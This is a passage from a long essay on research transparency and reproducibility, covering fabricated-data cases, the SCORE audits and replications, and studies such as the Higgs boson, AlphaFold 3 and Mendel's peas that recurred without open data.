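In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before they start, than at the bottom. Two of their three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, a car insurance company asked more than 13,000 customers to report their odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than the others. The researchers took this as a sign of honesty, because people who drive less can pay less for insurance.

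In 2020, the same researchers and two new colleagues published six further experiments in which signing at the top made no difference. One of these, with 1,235 participants, closely copied an original laboratory experiment. They also posted the old insurance data and pointed out that the two groups' average odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form. They suggested that the random assignment had gone wrong.

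The next year, the behavioral scientists who write the blog *Data Colada* inspected the file with a group of anonymous researchers. They found that customers were about as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and that the distances stopped abruptly at 50,000. Real mileages bunch around a typical value and then tail off. People tend to round when they report a number, and many of the earlier odometer readings ended in zeros, but the later readings showed no sign of rounding.

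The strangest clue was that about half of the earlier readings were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Nearly every Calibri reading had a matching Cambria reading that was up to 1,000 miles higher, as if someone had copied the customers and added a random number to each reading. The inspectors concluded that someone had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the paper. In 2023, the inspectors also reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

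Re-running the analysis could not have exposed this, because the false mileages would have produced the same published averages. The failed replications could not have exposed it either, because they tested other people on other tasks. A defender of the original claim could have argued that signing first works on real insurance forms but not in a laboratory. The inspection removed the evidence for that argument, and it was possible only because the researchers had posted the spreadsheet with its fonts intact. Other researchers likewise exposed LaCour and Green's 2014 study of political canvassing by finding irregularities in its data.

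### How often individual records expose false data

These are famous cases, so they can't show how often inspectors find problems. In 2021 John Carlisle, an anesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported on 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal over about three years, which he had checked for signs of false data such as duplicated patients or impossible values. For 153 he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he judged that 67 of these (44 percent) contained false data. For the other 373 he had only the manuscript with its summary figures, and he found false data in six (2 percent).

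Some of this gap probably arose because, for part of the period, the journal's editors asked for individual records mainly when they were already suspicious. Carlisle also made the judgments himself, and false data can result from carelessness as well as fraud. The 44 percent is therefore not an estimate for medical trials in general.

Still, the difference is very large. If only 10 percent of the 373 trials without individual records contained false data, Carlisle would have missed 31 of about 37 such trials. It is much harder to invent hundreds of believable patients than to invent averages that look ordinary.

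Anyone who judges openness by the number of errors it exposes has to consider how closely others could check the work. A journal that collects individual records will find more false trials than one that doesn't, and may look worse because of it. Leonelli and Lewandowsky point out that researchers face the same problem, since those who share their work risk a loss of reputation that less transparent colleagues avoid.

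### Whether the finding is true

The main objection to this view is that scrutiny without new data does not settle whether a finding is true. A study may pass both kinds of audit and still have reported a fluke, or fail them and still have reached a true conclusion. In Herndon and colleagues' corrected figures, growth still falls from 3.2 percent to 2.2 percent when debt passes the threshold, and checking the spreadsheet cannot show whether debt slowed growth or recessions pushed up debt. Similarly, the evidence that signing first is useless comes from the new experiments, not from the fabricated mileages.

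The best reply is that people often need to know whether a claim is still well supported before anyone can find out whether it is true. Doctors were already using the Duke predictions to assign treatments. A new trial would have taken years and put more patients at risk, while the reversed labels were a reason to stop immediately. When nobody can collect new data, as with the flood on the island, the only choice is whether to let others check the existing evidence.

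This view justifies openness for studies that nobody can repeat, without relying on claims about reproducibility rates. A clean audit still doesn't replace a replication that researchers could easily run. It is only weak evidence for a study's conclusion, especially if the auditor had little to examine, even though finding a serious error would be strong evidence against the study.

An audit can also save researchers from trying to replicate a fabricated result. If the insurance spreadsheet had been public in 2012, someone might have noticed its mismatched fonts before almost 6,000 people took part in the 2020 experiments on signing.

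## Do results that pass an audit hold up with new data?

The insurance spreadsheet failed an inspection, and new experiments on signing first also found no benefit. In most papers, nobody invented the data and the script returns the published numbers, so readers have to decide how much a passed audit should raise their confidence that a new study would find the same thing. The formal theory shows only that passing doesn't guarantee it. SCORE researchers have since audited many papers from the social and behavioral sciences, replicated many, and compared the outcomes for papers that had both.

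### How a paper can pass an audit and fail a replication

An audit can't show whether a significant result was due to chance. Suppose two studies report significant results, one for a real effect and one for an effect that doesn't exist. Both studies' scripts will return the published numbers when rerun on the original data. If other researchers repeat the first study with new data and 80 percent *power*, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second result will recur in the same direction only about 2.5 percent of the time, because the usual test gives a false alarm in 5 percent of studies when there is no effect, and half of those point the other way.

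Suppose 100 published results have flawless files and would all pass an audit, but only 60 are real and the other 40 are flukes. New studies with 80 percent power would replicate 48 of the real results and one of the flukes, for a total of 49.

Chance also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a walk helps students remember one more word, not the two the psychologist reported. Studies as small and noisy as hers would reach significance about 19 percent of the time. With 80 students, a gain must be at least about 1.8 words to be significant, so the significant studies would show an average gain of 2.3 words. If journals publish only those studies, readers will see accurately reported gains that average more than twice the true gain, and most repeats with the same number of students won't reach significance.

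Selective reporting makes this worse. If walking does nothing and the psychologist tries six unrelated memory tests, she has about a 14 percent chance that at least one will show a significant gain. Tyner and colleagues counted all the claims in 200 papers from these fields and estimated that about 90 percent (2,747 of 3,066) were significant. Without selection, a rate that high would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have about 90 percent power.

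The measurements may also be biased. If the psychologist scores the word lists herself and knows who walked, she may give credit for misspelled words only to the walkers. The inflated scores go into the spreadsheet and pass the audit. Another laboratory whose scorers don't know who walked may find no gain.

Sometimes both studies' results are correct. Walking might help students who are tested half asleep at eight in the morning but not students who are tested after lunch. If the two laboratories tested at different times of day and nobody thought this mattered, the first paper will look unreliable, even though its only fault is that it applied its result to all times of day.

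### SCORE's audits

SCORE drew its papers, all from 2009 to 2018, from 62 well-regarded journals in fields such as economics, psychology and education. For the audits, Miske and colleagues took a random sample of 600 papers, searched online for data and code, and emailed the authors if they found none. They got data for 24 percent of the papers and neither data nor code for 72 percent.

Researchers could test 143 papers, including some whose datasets they had to rebuild from sources such as census records. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 74 percent passed at least approximately and 54 percent precisely. The accepted manuscript gives slightly lower figures, 72 and 53 percent of 145 papers.

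For a *precise* match, every number the auditors checked for a claim had to be the same as in the paper. For an *approximate* match, the numbers had to be within 15 percent of the originals, and p-values within 0.05. This is quite lenient. If an audit of the memory study gave 1.75 words and a p-value of 0.06 instead of two words and 0.03, the claim would still count as an approximate match even though the result was no longer significant. The rule can also be harsh, because one wrong number, such as a misprinted sample size, can fail a claim whose effect is correct.

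The success rate depended heavily on what the auditors had to work with:

| What the auditors had | At least approximate match | Precise match |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
| The authors' data only | 73% | 43% |
| A dataset rebuilt from its original sources | 38% | 11% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript and covers only about 22 papers, so the true rate for approximate matches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 89 percent. In the manuscript, about 83 papers came with both data and code, and auditors rebuilt the data for about 40.

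A correct paper without shared data can fail a reproduction attempt, because whoever rebuilds the dataset may guess wrong about which records the original team dropped, how they combined variables, or which edition of a survey they used. Such failures therefore don't show that papers without shared data are much less accurate. *The reliability of replications* describes an experiment on this problem, in which teams were randomly given either the original study with its code or only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code got the same sign and the same side of the significance threshold as the original study 95.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.3 percent for teams without it. Teams with the code matched the original numbers to the second decimal place 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent for the others. Because the code was assigned at random, the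 quality of the original work can't explain these gaps.

### SCORE's replications

Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims of positive results from 164 papers. They used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began. They collected new data for 98 papers and used existing records for the other 66.

A replication counted as successful if it was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55 percent) replicated. Some papers contributed many claims, and when each paper counts equally, the rate is 49 percent. Papers replicated at similar rates on newly collected data (48 percent) and existing records (51 percent).

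The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted most of them to a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6 percent to about 1 percent for the typical finding.

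The replications had a median power of 99.6 percent to detect effects as large as the original studies reported, so bad luck seems an unlikely reason for failure if the true effects were that large. But the median replication had 545 participants and, by a rough calculation, only about a 65 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Some of the failed replications were therefore probably testing real effects that were much smaller than reported. The median original study had 206 participants and about a 30 percent chance of detecting the same correlation. Original studies of that size could hardly have produced 90 percent significant results without selection or a good deal of luck.

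Flukes can't explain all the failures either. In about 16 of the 164 papers, the replication was significant but showed a different pattern from the original. If the original effects didn't exist, about 2.5 percent of replications, or four papers, should have been significant in the opposite direction. The extra cases suggest that the context had changed or that a design flaw in at least one of the two studies produced a spurious effect. Large existing datasets can make small biases significant, so some of these reversals may provide little evidence about the original claim.

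Researchers disagree about whether 49 or 55 percent is a bad result. Rubin (2026), in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, points out that nobody has established what the rate should be. Researchers who explore risky ideas should expect more failures than those about to turn a finding into a treatment. Across six forecasting studies that Rubin examines, people expected about 63 percent of findings to replicate, and about 50 percent did. Rubin suggests that people lower their expectations. This seems reasonable for readers but is less satisfying as advice to a field, since researchers could also stop exaggerating their effects.

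### Whether the same papers pass both

The overall audit pass rate and replication rate don't show whether audits predict replication. If 74 percent of a group of papers pass an audit and 49 percent replicate, the share of passing papers that replicate could be anywhere from 31 to 66 percent. It would be 66 percent if all the replicable papers passed, in which case none of the failures would replicate, and 31 percent if every paper that failed the audit replicated. Finding out whether audits predict replication requires studying papers that have been through both an audit and a replication attempt.

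In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) correlated the outcomes of SCORE's audits, replications and robustness checks with one another. The three pairwise correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The abstract doesn't match these values to the pairs, so it is safest to work out what each would mean if it were the correlation between audits and replications.

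To turn a correlation into a forecast, treat both outcomes as a simple yes or no. Let *a* be the share of papers that pass an audit, *b* the share that replicate, and *r* the correlation between the two. Then:

Replication rate after a pass = b + r × √(b(1 − b)(1 − a)/a)

Replication rate after a fail = b − r × √(b(1 − b)a/(1 − a))

With *a* at 0.74 and *b* at 0.49, the first formula becomes 0.49 + 0.296r and the second becomes 0.49 − 0.843r.

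| Correlation between audit and replication | Chance of replicating after a pass | Chance of replicating after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 58% | 24% |
| −0.04 | 48% | 52% |
| −0.23 | 42% | 68% |

A reader who didn't know a paper's audit result would put the chance that its findings hold up with new data at 49 percent. Learning that the paper passed would change that forecast by at most nine percentage points, partly because most papers pass. Failure is rarer, and learning of it can change the forecast much more, by 25 points if the correlation between passing an audit and holding up with new data is 0.30.

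The forecast also depends on how strict the audit is. If only a precise match counts as a pass, *a* drops to 0.54, and a correlation of 0.30 gives a 63 percent chance of replicating after a pass and 33 percent after a fail. Even then, a pass only raises the forecast to what people in Rubin's six studies had expected of published findings in general.

People who read the papers seem to predict replication better than audit results do. The Center for Open Science reports that two groups of human forecasters in SCORE correctly predicted 76 and 78 percent of replication outcomes, by the best-performing measure for each group. Someone who predicted success for every paper that passed an audit and failure for the rest would be right about 63 percent of the time if the correlation between passing and replicating were 0.30, and 48 percent of the time if it were −0.04. The forecasters may have judged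 a different set of papers, so the comparison is rough. They could also use information that an audit doesn't cover, such as the sample size or how surprising the claim was.

### How far to trust the correlations

A correlation of −0.23 would mean that papers that fail audits are *more* likely to replicate. If this is the right value for audits and replications, chance or the selection of papers probably produced it, not any benefit from careless reporting. For example, auditors often had to rebuild datasets for studies that used public records, and results from rebuilt datasets often failed the audit. Findings that SCORE could test on existing records also shrank less. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that their median correlation fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, compared with a drop from 0.28 to 0.11 where researchers collected new data. If the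 kinds of study that are hard to rebuild also tend to have relatively stable findings, failed audits could go along with successful replications for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

The small number of papers is a more basic problem. Auditors tested only 143 papers, so no more than 143 can have gone through both an audit and a replication. Even if all of them had, a correlation of −0.04 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.12, and the forecast for a paper that passed its audit could be anywhere from 43 to 53 percent. If only 50 papers had gone through both, a correlation of 0.30 would have an interval from 0.02 to 0.53.

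Abatayo and colleagues warn that the correlation between audits and robustness checks is probably wrong, because SCORE chose claims for robustness checks partly according to whether they had passed an audit. This removed many of the failures, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. The way papers were selected may also have distorted the correlation between audits and replications. Auditors could test a paper only if they could get its data, and replicators mostly took on studies that were cheap enough to repeat. SCORE also picked 200 of the 600 audit papers for closer study because both kinds of check looked feasible. None of this shows whether the correlation is too high or too low.

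The connection between careful reporting and dependable results could be stronger than the correlation in SCORE's data, because both measures are noisy. One replication is poor evidence about a result's reproducibility rate, as Buzbas and Devezer argue, and one audit is an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the auditor may be the one who made the mistake. But a reader who uses one audit to predict one replication faces the same noise, so the observed correlation is still the right one for that prediction.

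SCORE's audits also count minor and serious errors as the same kind of failure. The Duke cancer predictions would have failed, and so would a paper that reported 400 participants instead of 480. These two failures probably aren't equally strong signs that a result won't hold up with new data, so a reader who knows what the auditor found should give that more weight than the average for all failed audits.

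### Comparing fields

Abatayo and colleagues also report results by field. Education had the highest replication rate (63 percent) but the lowest audit rate (25 percent), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43 percent) and one of the highest audit rates (70 percent). Someone could take this as proof that audits are useless or even misleading.

The evidence that education papers replicate more often than economics papers is weak. SCORE tried to replicate only 13 education papers and 24 economics papers, so the confidence intervals for their replication rates are wide, at 32 to 86 percent for education and 28 to 64 percent for economics. If two of the education papers that replicated had failed, the field's rate would have been about 48 percent, close to the average. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found no significant difference in replication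 rates between the six fields (p = 0.76).

The difference in audit rates is too large to be chance, but it probably has more to do with access to data than with accuracy. In the accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, authors had provided data for only two of the 69 education papers in the sample. Auditors completed work on nine education papers, so they must have rebuilt the data for at least seven. Across all fields, only 38 percent of rebuilt datasets passed. Economists had provided data for 39 percent of their papers, and many economics journals required it.

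Political science doesn't fit the pattern. Its authors provided data for 54 percent of papers, more than in any other field, and about 83 percent of its audited papers passed. Its replication rate was 52 percent, close to the overall average, though this is based on only 15 papers. Even a clear pattern across fields would be weak evidence about individual papers. Education researchers, for example, might study effects that are easier to replicate, and the education papers that passed their audits could still be more reliable than the rest.

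### Whether open papers replicate more often

To find out whether auditable papers replicate more often, someone would have to compare replication rates for papers with and without available data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* breaks down its results by field, year and type of replication data, and leaves other correlates to later work. SCORE has published its data, so someone could make the comparison, but they would have to account for data being much easier to get in some fields than in others.

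*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 85 percent of published claims passed a same-data check, and that 72 percent of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction under other reasonable analyses. Independent teams then looked for features of papers associated with this robustness, and data availability was not one of them. This is a reason not to treat open data as a sign of a robust result, but these analyses used the original data, so they don't show whether the results would hold up with new data.

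Transparent Replications, a project that repeats psychology studies, rates each study separately for transparency and replicability on a scale from 0 to 5. Eleven of its first dozen reports include both ratings. One study scored 4.5 for transparency and 0 for replicability, while the least transparent study scored 3 for transparency and 5 for replicability. The correlation between the two ratings is about −0.2, which with only 11 studies is no evidence of a relationship. Most of the studies scored well on both, so the project can't show how well results replicate when researchers share almost nothing.

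### Bem's experiments on precognition

In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show people can sense events before they happen. In the first, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer picked the position at random only after each guess, so the students should have been right about half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 percent of the time over about 1,560 guesses. Random guessing would do that well a little under 1 percent of the time.

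An auditor who counted the hits would also get 53.1 percent. That would be true if the students had foreseen the pictures, if they had been lucky, or if Bem had looked at several kinds of picture and emphasized the kind that worked. The students had no such advantage with the other pictures in the experiment. Bem described his procedures in detail and offered his software to other researchers, so they could repeat the experiment without guessing how it was done.

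The Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's experiment with far more openness than the original. Believers and skeptics agreed on the design beforehand. Participants' answers went into a public repository as they made them, so nobody could drop an inconvenient session, and outside auditors monitored the work. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues reported in 2023 that participants were right in 49.89 percent of nearly 38,000 guesses.

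With that many guesses, chance alone typically moves the result by about a quarter of a percentage point. The project's figure is much closer than that to 50 percent, and it differs from Bem's by about 12 times that amount. Openness could not make the effect recur, and Bem's original study was less open than the replication. But the public record made the failure hard to explain away, because anyone who suspected the skeptics of hiding successful sessions could count the guesses themselves.

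## Results that hold up although the original could not be audited

Researchers have several times reproduced results whose data or code outsiders couldn't get, so a study doesn't have to be auditable for its result to recur. In one famous case, only insiders could see the data. In another, the original data never existed, which makes it harder to say what anyone reproduced.

### The Higgs boson

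Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, as a sign of the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. On July 4, 2012, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. The teams, ATLAS and CMS, each had about 3,000 members and their own detector. The detectors sit at different points on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring in which protons collide.

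A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists look for what it leaves behind. Sometimes this is a pair of photons. From the photons' energies, E₁ and E₂, and the angle θ between them, physicists can calculate the mass of whatever produced the pair (in units where the speed of light is 1):

m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ))

Pairs of unrelated photons give a smooth spread of masses, and a new particle that decays into two photons adds a bump at its own mass. Combining photon pairs with another kind of decay, ATLAS put the mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS put it at 125.3. Each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.6, so a difference of 0.7 is unsurprising. In their published papers, ATLAS reported an excess of 5.9 standard deviations over the expected background, and CMS reported 5.0. If there were no new particle, an excess of at least five standard deviations at a given mass would occur about once in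 3.5 million tries.

Outsiders knew the question, the theory, the design of both detectors, the results, and the methods in outline. They could not get the collision data or most of the analysis code. CMS began releasing its 2012 data to the public in 2017, five years after the announcement.

Internal review provided many of the checks that a public audit would. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes how large collaborations check their own work before publishing. In 2012, CMS physicists fixed their rules for selecting events before they looked at the data where a signal might appear, so they couldn't adjust the rules to exaggerate an apparent signal. Colleagues outside the analysis then reviewed it, and the whole collaboration could comment on the draft. Thousands of people had access to the data, but all of them belonged to a team that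 hoped to make the discovery.

The other experiment provided a check that didn't depend on trusting insiders. ATLAS measures photon energies with lead plates in liquid argon, while CMS uses lead tungstate crystals, so a calibration error in one detector was unlikely to produce a bump at the same mass in the other. But the teams weren't fully independent, because they shared the accelerator, theoretical predictions and some simulation software.

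Two experiments can also agree and both be wrong. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest excess of photon pairs at around 750 GeV, and physicists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it. The excess disappeared the next year, when each team had about four times as much new data. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* also includes a false result that had "alarmingly successful replications." The evidence for the Higgs boson, by contrast, was much stronger from the start, and both teams found the particle again in new collisions at higher energy.

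The case shows that a result can recur, and scientists can recognize that it has, without outsiders having the data. It doesn't show that a result needs no audit, because insiders audited this one thoroughly. Few fields could afford the same arrangement, since each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, an AI system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins together with the molecules that attach to them, including possible drugs. The data were public, but when Josh Abramson and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in May 2024, they did not release the code or the trained model. Outsiders could use a website that at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept most drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code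 and never got it. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest to the journal.

The AlphaFold 3 paper came with a long technical supplement that set out the algorithms step by step, and most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. Several groups started rebuilding the system. The Chinese company Baidu released its version, HelixFold3, in August 2024, and an American startup, Chai Discovery, released Chai-1 in September. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use on November 11 and let academics apply for the trained model. Boltz-1, a version from MIT that companies could use freely, followed within a week or so.

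Chai Discovery compared its system, Chai-1, with AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures used to test whether a program can place a small molecule within two angstroms (two ten-billionths of a meter) of its measured position. Chai-1 succeeded on 77 percent and AlphaFold 3 on 76 percent, a difference of about four molecules, so the two were effectively level. However, AlphaFold 3 outperformed the rebuilt systems on most tasks in FoldBench, a broader comparison from 2025 that covers proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules.

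Chai-1, too, differed from AlphaFold 3, in that it added information from a language model trained on protein sequences. It is still good evidence that a system of this general design can reach this accuracy, and Drummond would probably have liked the differences. But a claim about AlphaFold 3's own program could be settled only by testing that program.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the systems learned from largely the same archive. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and another rebuilt system on about 2,600 structures released after the systems' training data ended. All four did much worse on structures unlike anything in the training data, so they may have reached similar scores partly by memorizing similar examples.

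Still, the case shows that other people don't always need the original code, even for a complicated program. In this case, they needed an unusually full description, public data, and months of work by well-funded specialists. The AI agents in *RECLAIM* didn't have that much time or help from specialists, and they usually failed without code.

### Mendel's peas

In 1866 Gregor Mendel reported that when he crossed peas with yellow seeds and peas with green seeds, all the offspring had yellow seeds. In the next generation, he counted 6,022 yellow seeds out of 8,023, or 75.1 percent, and the rest were green. His theory predicts 75 percent yellow. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher combined the results of all of Mendel's experiments and calculated that chance would produce such a close fit to the theory only about 7 times in 100,000. Fisher suspected that an assistant had adjusted the counts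 to please Mendel. Nobody can check this, because Mendel's notes did not survive.

The laws of inheritance don't depend on whether Mendel's counts were honest, because other researchers found the same ratios. Several botanists did so around 1900, and in 1909 Arthur Darbishire counted about 145,000 seeds, of which 75.1 percent were yellow, close to the 75 percent expected from Mendel's 3:1 ratio.

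### A canvassing study with invented data

In December 2014, Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, reported in *Science* that a single doorstep conversation could change people's minds about same-sex marriage. They said canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center had visited 972 voters, talking to some about marriage and others about recycling. Online surveys that seemed unrelated to the visits then tracked the voters' opinions on a five-point scale.

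After five days, voters who had discussed marriage were about half a point more supportive than voters who had discussed recycling, whether the canvasser was gay or straight. After nine months, the reported effect of gay canvassers had grown to 0.77 points, while that of straight canvassers had fallen to 0.07. LaCour and Green concluded that contact with a gay person made the change last.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two graduate students at Berkeley, admired LaCour and Green's study and wanted to extend it. In May 2015 they launched a pilot, and a far smaller share of voters agreed to take their survey than the 12 percent the study had reported. When they contacted the survey firm for advice, it said it didn't know the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

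Broockman and Kalla went back to the data, which LaCour had posted in a public archive, and Peter Aronow, a statistician at Yale, joined them. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), they first re-ran one of the main analyses and got exactly the published effect of 6.8 points, so the data would have passed an audit limited to that check.

Broockman and colleagues then inspected the answers to a "feeling thermometer," on which people rate their feelings toward a group from 0 to 100. People's answers usually change a good deal from one survey to the next, but in this file the first and second surveys had a correlation of 0.97. In the first survey, 19 percent of one comparison group had answered exactly 50, as people tend to, but in the second only 3 percent did. The first set of answers was also statistically indistinguishable from a 2012 national survey. When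 they added random noise to the national data, the result looked just like LaCour's later surveys. They had the national data only because the researcher behind an unrelated article had posted it.

*Science* retracted the paper on May 28. In the notice, *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) wrote that LaCour's lawyer had confirmed that participants never received the payments the paper described and that its statement about funding was untrue. LaCour had not produced the original survey data, and he disagreed with the retraction. According to PBS, he denied the accusations and said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed. Bartlett (2015) reports in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* that LaCour had claimed $793,000 in grants and later admitted there were none. Green, who had asked for the retraction, told Retraction Watch in *10 years after the downfall of a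 same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) that failing to verify the original survey data was a serious mistake.

### The experiment that followed

Broockman and Kalla (2016) carried on with their own study, this time about prejudice against transgender people. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters in the Miami area, of whom 1,825 (2.7 percent) filled in a first survey. They randomly assigned these respondents to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. In the former, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to think about how transgender people might feel. A typical conversation lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers reached 501 people, and between 385 and 429 of them answered each of the four follow-up surveys.

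People who had talked about transgender people rated them about ten points higher on the feeling thermometer than the recycling group did. A broader measure of acceptance still showed a clear difference after three months. The results on policy were weaker. In the first two follow-ups, the two groups did not differ in their support for a law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people didn't know the word "transgender," so they added a definition to the question. A difference then appeared, and after three months it was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. They called this significant using a one-sided test, but it would narrowly miss the usual two-sided threshold.

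Broockman and Kalla published their data and code, and a Berkeley colleague independently confirmed that the surveys had taken place. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) presented their experiment as evidence that the retracted paper had been right. In the same interview, Broockman and Kalla said more cautiously that the retraction had left the original hypothesis unproven but not disproved.

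Kalla and Broockman (2019) report three more experiments, with 6,869 voters in seven places, in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. Conversations in which canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories reduced hostility toward unauthorized immigrants for at least four months, while conversations that offered only arguments had no detectable effect. A second door-to-door experiment on attitudes toward transgender people reduced prejudice about half as much as the one in Miami. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, put the average effect of such canvassing at about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

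By 2025, Kalla had counted at least nine or ten replications "in various forms," though the same two researchers conducted most of the experiments described here. Other teams have had some success. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a language model hold a similar conversation about immigration with some of their 1,108 participants, and still detected a small reduction in prejudice five weeks later. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), a field experiment on jail policy, concluded that the method is "not a panacea." The Assembly reports that Broockman and Kalla found no effect in their one experiment on abortion.

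### Whether anyone reproduced the canvassing result

LaCour and Green's paper described the findings of a survey that, as far as anyone can tell, never took place, so strictly speaking there was no result to reproduce. The Miami experiment was an early test of a hypothesis that the retracted paper had made popular.

It also supports only part of that hypothesis. The idea that a short conversation can reduce prejudice for months has held up reasonably well, though later studies found smaller effects. The retracted paper's more distinctive claim was that the effect lasts only if the canvasser belongs to the group being discussed. In Miami, both transgender and non-transgender canvassers had lasting effects, and in later experiments Kalla and Broockman found no significant difference between canvassers who belonged to the group and those who didn't. None of these experiments tested opinions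 about same-sex marriage.

Someone who invents data for a plausible idea will sometimes be right. Suppose forgers write up 100 hypotheses, half of which are true. New studies with 80 percent power would confirm 40 of the true ones and about one of the false ones, so about 41 fabricated results would appear to replicate. A successful replication is therefore evidence for the claim, but much weaker evidence that the original work was sound.

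The canvassing case is also an awkward example of closed research, because the data file was public and only the original survey responses were missing. Broockman later said that "the hero here is open data." The paper had also misled Broockman and Kalla into planning to recruit voters by a method that seemed to get a high response rate. Once they knew that the method was unproven, they had to design another one. The inspection improved their replication, although they could have gone ahead without it.

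### What the cases have in common

In all of these cases, other researchers knew the question, at least the outline of the method, and the reported result, but they lacked the data, the code or any assurance that the records were sound.

| Case | What others had | What others lacked | Claim that the case refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson | Question, theory, detector designs, outline of the methods, results | Collision data and most analysis code | Outsiders need the data for a result to recur |
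| AlphaFold 3 | Question, detailed description, most training data, test scores | Code and trained model, for six months | Others need the original code to rebuild a method |
| Mendel | Question, breeding procedure, total counts | His notes, and confidence in the counts | The original records must be available and sound |
| Canvassing | Question, conversation technique, reported results, an invented data file | Genuine survey responses | A claim needs real data behind its first report to hold up later |

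These cases fit the formal argument that a replication doesn't need the original data values. They also show that the missing parts weren't strictly necessary in practice, since people managed without them. They don't rule out the weaker claim that researchers will usually find it hard to do without them. The physicists had a second detector, and Chai Discovery had investors. Mendel's successors needed only pea plants and time, and a laboratory that wants to repeat the memory study after the psychologist has lost her spreadsheet is closer to their position.

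None of the cases involves a study that was closed in every respect, like those in the imaginary closed collaboratorium.

### The closed studies nobody hears about

Someone who thinks openness is necessary could fairly object that these examples are a biased sample. People remember the discovery of the Higgs boson and Mendel's experiments because the results held up. When a laboratory can't reproduce the result of a closed study, it often can't tell whether the study or its own attempt was wrong, so it may drop the subject without publishing.

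Suppose laboratories try to repeat 100 closed studies and succeed with 40. If they publish all the successes but only six of the failures, a reader will find 46 attempts with a success rate of 87 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. Research on prejudice may have this problem too. Lowe (2024) notes that field experiments on contact between groups tend to find that it reduces prejudice, but also show signs of unpublished failures and of researchers adjusting their analyses until the results become significant.

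Despite this objection, one genuine counterexample refutes the strict claim, however that example was found. But because of it, nobody can use a few famous successes to estimate how often closed research holds up.

Reporting bias can also make closed work look less reproducible than it is. In 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar, and gave so few details that other laboratories worked partly from news reports. Those laboratories' failures to repeat the result became famous. But a laboratory that successfully repeats a closed study as a first step in its own project may see no reason to publish the success.

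A better estimate needs a list of attempts kept regardless of outcome. Raff's notes on rebuilding machine-learning papers are a rare example. Among papers without released code, he rebuilt 70 and failed to rebuild 49. If he had reported only the successes, closed work would have looked easy to reproduce, and there would be no record of most of the failures.

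## How much of a study must be communicated before others can repeat it

A laboratory can repeat a study without the original data, but it has to know what the first laboratory did. Researchers can share or withhold each part of a study separately, and a second team may need some parts more than others. The most detailed record of what replicators need to know about procedures comes from cancer research.

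### What cancer papers left out

Preclinical cancer researchers test ideas in cells and animals before anyone tries them on patients. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact preclinical papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the published paper alone.

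| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Selected for replication | 193 |
| Protocol complete from the paper alone | 0 |
| Protocol submitted for peer review | 97 |
| Protocol accepted and published | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
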